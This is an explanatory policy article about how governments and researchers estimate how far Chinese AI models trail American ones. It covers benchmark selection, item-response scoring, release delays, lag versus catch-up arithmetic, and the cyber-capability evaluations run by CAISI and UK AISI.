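# How governments estimate foreign AI progress, and how the estimates shape domestic safety policy

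## What is being estimated, and who needs the answer

Governments try to estimate how capable other countries' artificial intelligence (AI) is, and how it compares with what their own companies can build. They usually express the difference as the number of months by which one country's best systems lead another's. That figure matters to officials who control exports of advanced chips and to people who defend networks against cyberattack. Legislators come across it when they debate how strictly to regulate domestic developers. Most of the public evidence concerns American estimates of Chinese companies, but the British government tests Chinese systems too, and Chinese officials watch American ones. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws,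 according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule that would require developers to test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities before release, and would let a regulator hold a system back until it passed. A witness objects that a foreign rival is only months behind. Nobody can check this objection as stated, though it may be sound. The witness might be comparing the systems both countries have released, or guessing at what sits unreleased in each country's laboratories. The figure might come from a mathematics test, a hacking test, or the rival's own publicity.

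A witness could quote any of three quite different estimates of how far V4 Pro, a system the Chinese company DeepSeek released in spring 2026, was behind American systems. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American systems two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper put it three to six months behind, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, then ran its own tests, some with questions that are not public, and estimated a gap of about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

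With a sound figure, the legislators would still want to know how sure the estimator is, whether the rival would keep its speed if the leader slowed down, and how large a lead is enough. The rival might slow down too, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses this at length. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

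### Models, compute and the frontier

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. Developers train a model by starting with parameters that produce nonsense and adjusting them repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model writes good text or working code. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the best level yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual American examples. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba are among the Chinese companies that analysts compare with them.

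The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date, and the public frontier means the most capable models that developers have released by then. People often say "the frontier" when they have evidence only about the public frontier.

Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. Researchers measure the compute that went into a model by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI models, estimates that DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its figure for Grok 4, an American model from later that year, is more than a hundred times larger, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

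Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can run it on their own machines and test it as they please. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet. Chinese companies have mostly released their best models as open-weight, and American companies mostly have not. Comparing open models with closed ones is still different from comparing China with America, because OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed.

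Which skill a comparison covers also matters, and a press report can drop that detail. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported this as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and a leading American model, although the result covered only hacking. Across many skills, Epoch AI measured a smaller gap between open and closed models in the first months of 2026, about four months on average.

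### Why a model needs testing

Analysts can learn more from photographs about a rival's missiles than about its AI models. They may miscount missiles or mistake a decoy for a real one, but missiles have a size and a location, and a good photograph of a launch site resolves a lot of uncertainty. A satellite can also photograph the building that houses the AI chips, and perhaps show how much power it draws, but a finished model is a file, and no photograph can show whether it can write a working cyberattack.

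Computing power helps show what a laboratory could build, but it is rather loose evidence of what the laboratory has built. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's, but Chinese models only about six months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scores 145. Grok 3, an American model from February of that year, scores 139, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took some eighty times as much compute. This is partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a company that arrives later can copy what has already worked.

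The remaining method is to test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and record how many it gets right. The evaluator then finds when the leading country's models first did as well and expresses the gap in months. The gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, CAISI (2026) matched the model's overall ability to an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability to one from February 2026. The model was therefore two months closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall.

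Newspaper verdicts can swing much further than that. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a ranking for programming web pages and other things that users see. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models on hacking tasks. Both results can be true, but neither is an estimate of the overall American lead, and the programming ranking was a weaker basis than the hacking tests for a headline about that lead.

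### Why the best model may be out of sight

Outsiders often cannot test a laboratory's best model because they don't have access to it. Developers usually have a model for some time before the public does, while they check it for faults, prepare the computers to serve it, or wait for a good moment to release it. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 and opened it to outside developers in April 2025. For nearly four months, anyone who compared only the models on public sale would have underestimated the American frontier.

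A laboratory may also use a model internally and never sell it. A safety rule can delay release too, if it requires developers to test for longer. The public frontier would then fall further behind the true one without any change in what the laboratories can do.

Even testing a released model may not show everything it can do. American companies put safeguards on their strongest models to block dangerous requests, so an ordinary customer who asks for a cyberattack learns little about whether the model could carry one out. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem in the Kimi K3 test because they could run the American models with the safeguards switched off. They had no similar access to any models Moonshot had not yet released.

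All of this applies to both countries. An unseen American model makes the true American lead longer than it appears publicly, while an unseen Chinese model makes it shorter. It is hard to tell from public evidence alone how much these effects offset each other.

### Three kinds of estimator

Intelligence agencies can use human sources, intercepted messages and satellite pictures to learn what a foreign laboratory never meant to publish. But they cannot test a model they have not obtained, and they can seldom show anyone their evidence. Their sources may also be wrong, or the target may be feeding them false information. Readers outside government mostly learn that secret material exists. For example, the joint report on Chinese models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued in November lists a classified annex after its public ones. When the agencies do release something,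 it is usually a warning or an accusation, such as the September 2026 statement in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

Government testing bodies can run any released foreign model under conditions they control, but they have no more access to unreleased foreign models than anyone else. They do have better access to domestic models than outsiders do, because domestic companies cooperate with them. They also publish their methods, so sceptics can see what they did. Even released models can be hard to test fully. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had made its parameters available, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their hacking tests. Their score for its overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their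 scores for the other models.

Outside researchers, at Epoch AI and at universities and think tanks, can use only public information: released models, technical papers, prices and chip sales. They have no secrets to protect, so anyone can check their calculations. Epoch AI publishes a table in which it labels its confidence in each estimate of training compute. The label is generally "confident" or "likely" for the open-weight Chinese models, but "unknown" for many of the closed models, including most of Anthropic's and Google's in the table. These researchers therefore have better data on the compute used to train DeepSeek's models than on the compute used by several laboratories in their own country.

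The three also borrow from each other. Agencies can read the published tests, and journalists and officials quote the researchers. Several reports that agree on a figure may therefore all rely on the same few benchmarks, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

### Probability and confidence

An estimate of a rival's AI progress should give both a probability and a confidence level. The probability is how likely the judgement is to be true. The confidence level, which analysts give as low, moderate or high, is a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

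American intelligence officers took a long time to settle how to express likelihood. James Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency tried this as an experiment in January 1976. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must choose from a fixed list of terms, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

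| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In an invented example, an analyst might write: "It is likely that China's best model is between four and nine months behind the best American one. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nearly all our evidence comes from models that their makers chose to release." The first sentence gives the likelihood and the second gives the confidence level.

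A coin toss shows the difference between likelihood and confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows only that the coin may be bent, but not which way, might also say 50%, but with low confidence. After ten heads in a row, the second person should change their estimate a lot, while the first should barely change theirs. A legislator who hears "likely, with low confidence" should likewise be prepared for the estimate to change, perhaps while a bill based on it is still in committee.

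A margin of error on a test score is different from both statements, and so is a range of past gaps. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, plus or minus 28, on its own scale, at 95% confidence. That margin covers noise in CAISI's test results, not the possibility that DeepSeek had a better unreleased model. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. That range describes how much the gap varied over three years. It does not mean that today's gap is equally likely to be four months or fourteen.

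### The position at the end of 2026

Most estimates that measure the gap in months put the United States ahead of China, usually by about three to nine months. CAISI's estimate of eight months, from May, is near the top of that range. ChinaTalk in December put China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours six and a half. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of three to six months that might grow to nine as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models they can learn from. Remarks by executives and officials vary more widely, and PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* collected examples that start at "nanoseconds". Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap in performance as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report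 shows*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the leading models improve on the performance scale, so they conflict with the other estimates less than the headlines suggest. All of these estimates rest on models that outsiders can examine. If the American or British intelligence agencies have a detailed estimate that includes unreleased models, it is not public.

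## Defining a lead before measuring it

A witness who tells legislators that a rival is eight months behind probably means the leader's models were about as good eight months ago as the rival's are now. A legislator considering a pause may take this to mean that the rival needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. Another may think the rival will be ahead in eight months. A good estimate of one of these three quantities can be a bad estimate of the others.

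### Lag, catch-up time and overtaking

Suppose that each country's best model has a score on a common scale. Call the difference between the two scores G, the capability gap. The leader's best score rises by gL points a month and the rival's by gR. If both speeds stay constant:

- The lag is G/gL. It is the time since the leader first reached the level the rival has today.
- The catch-up time is G/gR. It is the time the rival will need to reach the level the leader has today.
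- The time to overtake is G/(gR − gL), provided the rival is faster. Otherwise the rival never overtakes.

Suppose a leader is 400 points ahead of its rival on CAISI's scale and gains 50 points a month. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by nine. If the rival's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the leader's has a 90% chance. For comparison, CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 460 points apart.

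| Rival's speed (points a month) | Lag | Catch-up time | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 months | 10 months | never |
| 50 | 8 months | 8 months | never |
| 65 | 8 months | about 6 months | about 27 months |

The lag is the same in every row, although the slowest rival is falling further behind and the fastest will eventually overtake the leader. At 40 points a month, the rival falls another 10 points behind each month, and after a year its lag is more than ten months. At 65, the rival reaches the leader's present level in about six months, but by then the leader has gained another 300 points. Tests of today's models can measure the lag, but the other two figures also require a forecast of the rival's speed. The time to overtake is very sensitive to that forecast. If the fast rival gained 55 points a month instead of 65, it would need 80 months to overtake instead of 27.

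*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged American models and how long Chinese companies would need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. K3 had no exact American match because models arrive in jumps. Its lag was 4.4 months measured against the American model just above it, 5.3 months against the one just below, and 6.1 months using trend lines through both countries' models. The central estimates for matching Mythos Preview ran from 8.6 to 11 months after its launch in April 2026. Counted from K3's announcement in July, that leaves roughly five to eight months, which is the catch-up time as defined above.

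### Allowing for release delay

This arithmetic needs the dates on which laboratories first had their models, and outsiders usually know only the release dates. Say the leader released a model in January and the rival released its equal in September, so that the observed lag is eight months. If the leader had held its model for three months and the rival had held its own for one, the leader reached that level in October and the rival in August, ten months apart. In general:

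true lag = observed lag + leader's release delay − rival's release delay

If the leader's delay was one month and the rival's five, the same observed eight months would conceal a true lag of only four.

The delays are hard to measure even for American models. Anthropic's staff had a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch on 7 April. scaling01 could not tell whether the staff's version was the same as the one launched, so it used the launch date.

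The formula for the lag uses the leader's release delay for the older model that the rival has just matched, but the catch-up time depends on what each side has built since. If the leader gains 50 points a month and delays release by three months, its unreleased model is 150 points above its best released one. If the rival gains 40 points a month and delays release by one month, its unreleased model is 40 points above its best released one. The true gap is therefore 510 points, compared with 400 between the released models, and the catch-up time is nearly 13 months instead of ten.

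A rule on releases should therefore be judged by a different measure of the lead than a rule on training. Suppose a testing requirement lengthens the leading country's release delay from three months to five, while its laboratories keep training as before. The observed lag shrinks from eight months to six. Newspapers may report that the rival is catching up, although the true lag is still ten months. The country has lost two months of public use, during which some customers may switch to the rival and network defenders must wait for the better model. To judge that loss, legislators need the lag between released models.

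A rule that limits training lowers gL itself. Legislators considering such a rule need to know the true gap, including unreleased models, and how long the rival would take to catch up. If the leader stopped training, the rival would catch up as soon as it had covered G.

### Months, points and percentages

Whether there is a steady lead can depend on the measure used. Stanford's AI Index found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", Business Today reported. But according to Epoch AI, American companies developed every frontier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 onwards.

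Percentage scores can understate the gap between two models when both are near a test's ceiling. If the leader's model solves 99% of the tasks and the rival's solves 97%, they are only two percentage points apart, but the rival's model fails three times as often. On an odds-based scale like CAISI's, the gap is about 200 points, the same as between a model that solves 50% and one that solves 75%. At the leader's rate of 50 points a month, the rival is about four months behind.

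A ceiling on a measure also guarantees that the gap will close eventually. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially, with both benefiting from better chips and methods. They proved that on any measure with an upper limit, the two developers' scores converge in the long run, however fast the richer one spends. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

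Their example is a pair of software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so she will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and for that purpose the expensive model keeps its advantage. The comparison doesn't fit countries exactly, because Chinese companies' budgets grow too, but legislators face the same choice of measure. If they fear that a foreign model will help someone make a particular weapon, the relevant measure is when it becomes good enough to do so, and a lead beyond that level gives no protection. The size of the lead continues to matter if they fear a contest between attackers and defenders in which the better model keeps winning.

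### Whose lead, and in what

A country's best laboratory can be well ahead of its others. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Google already behind Chinese models in July 2026. The index leans towards programming and other commercially useful work. Officials writing a safety rule for the most dangerous models should compare the best laboratory on each side. An average over several companies is more useful to an official who wants to know whether the domestic industry will keep its customers.

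In China the average may depend heavily on one company. The newsletter writer aiproem reports in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* that, according to people in the field, DeepSeek openly releases a base model near the frontier, and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. If they are right, the other companies' speed depends partly on whether DeepSeek keeps releasing its base models.

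The choice of skill matters just as much. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and according to scaling01 none of them covered hacking, biology or chemistry. A regulator worried about biological weapons could have learned almost nothing relevant from them. K3 matched the best American models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill makes research experiments cheaper, so it affects how fast the rival will progress, though it is not dangerous in itself. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind an American model seven months older.

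A lead in models is also different from a lead in chips. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes a substantial lead in compute for democracies and urges them not to squander it. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but the distinction between models and chips is sound. A chip count is weak evidence about today's models but better evidence about gR and how many copies of a model the country can run at once, and officials who set export controls need to know both.

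A few months' lead in models may mean little to military planners, because armed forces take years to absorb AI (The Cipher Brief, 2026). The two governments may also have different goals. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A country could lead in adopting AI in these workplaces even if its models were somewhat worse.

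Whether to count secret state projects also depends on the decision. A trade official can ignore a model that nobody can buy, but a legislature considering limits on training cannot, because the hidden model might take the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in one of its scenarios. But in that scenario the United States and China have agreed to restrain AI development and inspectors are looking for cheating, so the figure is a poor guide to secret projects today.

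### When the speeds change

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, so an eight-month lead equals a little over nine points. At half that speed, the same lead would equal fewer than five.

Changes of speed also make it risky to convert points into months. If the leader in the invented example doubles its speed today, from 50 points a month to 100, G/gL drops from eight months to four. The true lag is still eight months, because the leader was at the rival's current level eight months ago. Epoch AI's averages for early 2026 show a similar mismatch. Open-weight models trailed closed models by 8 points and by four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months. Jumps between releases are a likely reason.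 Just after a big release, the gap in points is wide even though the leader passed the rival's level only recently.

A much larger change would come if AI took over a good part of AI research, since each better model would help build the next one sooner. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a scale that runs from AI able to automate machine-learning engineering to AI better than human scientists in every field. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The leader crosses the whole scale in 18 months, spending about 15 months on the first half and about three on the second. A three-month lead therefore covers about 4% of the scale at the start but half of it at the end, so a rival that stayed exactly three months behind would be only halfway up when the leader finished. These numbers are an illustration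 rather than a forecast, since Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumed the tenfold increase.

Some analysts fear that one state could gain a decisive advantage over the rest in such a spurt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take that fear seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they also report the opposing view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

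There is decent evidence that the capabilities behind a lead have spread quickly so far. Cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year, as Fogelson and colleagues note. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) adds that developers improve most in the skills where they trail, perhaps because the early gains in any skill are the easiest, though its data cannot confirm that explanation. The gap in points can still grow while the lag in time stays short. If Chinese models had stayed exactly seven months behind while the frontier's rate of progress nearly doubled, the gap in points would have nearly doubled too.

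Diffusion also makes the rival's speed depend on the leader's. In Gan's model, the rival advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. In the invented example, suppose the rival gains 10 points a month from its own research and another 10% of the 400-point gap from the leader. It then moves at 50 points a month, the same as the leader, and will reach the leader's present level in eight months if the leader keeps going. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to copy every month and slows down. It then takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months to catch up, where G is the gap when the leader stops, or about 16 months in this example. Copying alone can narrow the gap but can't put the rival ahead, so to overtake the leader, the rival's own research must outpace the leader's progress.

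Gan's main example uses a six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months against a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they would require, about 81% of the rival's initial progress, so the doubling is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan does show mathematically that, with diffusion of this kind, catching up to a stopped leader takes longer than the lag.

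Much of the disagreement about future leads is about whether a rival can copy a model that its developer has not released. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires access to those outputs. If a laboratory kept its best models for its own research, rivals would have to steal them or make the same discoveries themselves. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their strongest models, largely because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. Most of the evidence that AI advances spread quickly comes from years when companies sold their best models within months of building them, so it is weaker evidence about a period when they don't.

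## Testing a rival's released models

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind measures the lag between released models. CAISI chose a set of tests, combined the results into one score, and worked out when American models had first matched that score. The choice of tests affected the estimate far more than the two later steps did.

### CAISI's test of V4 Pro

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI could run its own copy on cloud servers using DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI also repeated the GPQA-Diamond science test and got the same result DeepSeek had published. This was a sensible check because a badly installed copy would make the model look worse than it is.

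CAISI committed to a set of tests before it knew the results, and it reported nine benchmarks in five domains. Two are held out, meaning their questions are not public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model works out a rule from a few examples. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, the model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

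The table gives the results for V4 Pro, two leading American models and a smaller, cheaper American one, GPT-5.4 mini.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
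| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

In the hacking and software tests, the models worked as agents that could run commands, read the output and try again. A model that keeps trying for longer will often solve more, so CAISI gave them all the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The budget was one million weighted tokens for the hacking challenges and PortBench, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), tokens the model writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens it reads, including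 repeats, count at another 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, therefore uses 830,000 weighted tokens.

### From answers to a score

CAISI combined the results using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

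P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of success on a task is the logistic function of the model's ability (θ) minus the task's difficulty (δ). When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so the same increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

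This method can compare older models that took older benchmarks with newer models that took harder ones, because some models took both. CAISI's chart of progress over time draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI also used IRT to estimate the 32% in the table, because it ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges.

CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise the 285 hacking challenges would have counted far more than the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME. But a benchmark's influence also depends on how difficult its tasks are for the model being tested. If a model has probability P of solving a task, the result adds information about its ability in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time. The mathematics problems therefore did little to separate the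 best models, although mathematics had a fifth of the weight.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, and the margin of error does not show how uneven its abilities are.

### From a score to months

A 200-point lead on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies them by 3^2.3, or about 12. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has nearly 60%. In later reports, CAISI says that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the factor about 14, so the threefold figure is evidently rounded.

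The percentages in the table seem to show a smaller gap. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about four times V4 Pro's. This is partly because averaging shrinks the gap in odds when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the weaker model solves 90% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half. A model with 12 times the odds on every task would solve 99% and 39%. The two models' overall scores would be about 48% and 69%, and the odds calculated from those scores differ by a factor of only about two and a half.

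CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If American models gained 460 points in those eight months, they gained about 58 a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score, ±28 points, equals about half a month of progress. Combining the errors on both scores gives about ±40 points, or three weeks.

The frontier didn't rise evenly, though. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, so the first 200 points took about six months and the remaining 260 took about two. At the slower rate, 28 points correspond to nearly a month of progress, which is still a small error in an eight-month lag.

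### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave two months

The table also shows how DeepSeek could report results that put V4 Pro only two months behind. On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro is within five percentage points of Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, and it is ahead on four of those six. It trails by 14 points on the hacking challenges, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's report included none of these three. Choosing different tests moved the estimate by six months, about twelve times as much as the margin of error on the score.

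CAISI's results fit two explanations of why DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 44% on PortBench, a hidden one. DeepSeek may have trained the model on the public questions. A simpler explanation is that V4 Pro may be good at exam questions and routine software repairs, and weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same gap, with 73% and 41%, so either OpenAI's small model was also trained on the public questions or SWE-Bench Verified is poor at telling middling models from excellent ones. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public too, and that counts against the first explanation.

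The kind of work the tests cover matters more to a legislator than the reason. A model that can answer a chemistry question but fails partway through a long network attack is less dangerous to network defenders than its exam results suggest.

### Kimi and GLM

CAISI (2025) had already found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model trailed GPT-5 on seven of eight benchmarks, by half a point on a general-knowledge test and by more than 33 points on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench. CAISI did not estimate how many months the model lagged. Moonshot released K2 Thinking about three months after GPT-5 came out, so the lag was presumably longer than that, but the scores alone don't show how much longer.

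The assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gave better evidence on lags. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and the release dates of the American models that CAISI matched it to imply lags of about six months overall and four in hacking, for which CAISI fitted a separate IRT model. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

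A change in the tests may account for some of the two months that China appears to have gained between May and July in CAISI's two reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered four domains and left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done especially badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

The British tests are a useful check because UK AISI wrote many of its own hacking tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' success on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, the same match CAISI had found, and V4 Pro did about as well as a model five months older. UK AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must break into in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on the range as an American model released just under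 seven months before it. V4 Pro fell short of a model seven months older that was not at the frontier for hacking even at release. V4 Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, although UK AISI's headline estimate for the two models is four to seven months.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same range. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress such as crashing the program. K3 reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on 20.

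Averages can also make a model look safer than it is. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 was able to do this despite being months behind the best American models.

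### Comparing the estimates

The joint test of K3, which the two institutes last updated in August, appears to be CAISI's latest published evaluation of a Chinese model as of December 2026. The public figures for later Chinese models come from private researchers and are often in percentages or points instead of months.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It compared DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware reports a much wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index later in the autumn, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index comes from Arena, a website where people compare two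 models' replies and vote for the better one (The Next Web, 2026).

| Estimate | Date | Scope | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, China and US | 2023 to 2025 | many skills | combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | four domains | eight separate benchmarks | behind GPT-5 on seven; no lag given |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | early 2026 | many skills | combined index | 4 months on average |
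| Stanford, in The Next Web | March 2026 | users' preferences | votes between pairs of replies | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro, as read by CAISI | spring 2026 | tests DeepSeek chose | developer's own scores | 2 months |
| CAISI, V4 Pro | May 2026 | five domains | IRT, two held-out tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | four domains; hacking | IRT, one held-out test | about 6 months; about 4 in hacking |
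| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | July 2026 | hacking | 70 short tasks; simulated networks | 4 to 5 months; about 7 or more |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | hacking | ExploitBench; simulated network | far behind; no lag given |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | autumn 2026 | hacking | matching scores to older closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | questions and puzzles | LiveBench scores | 3% |
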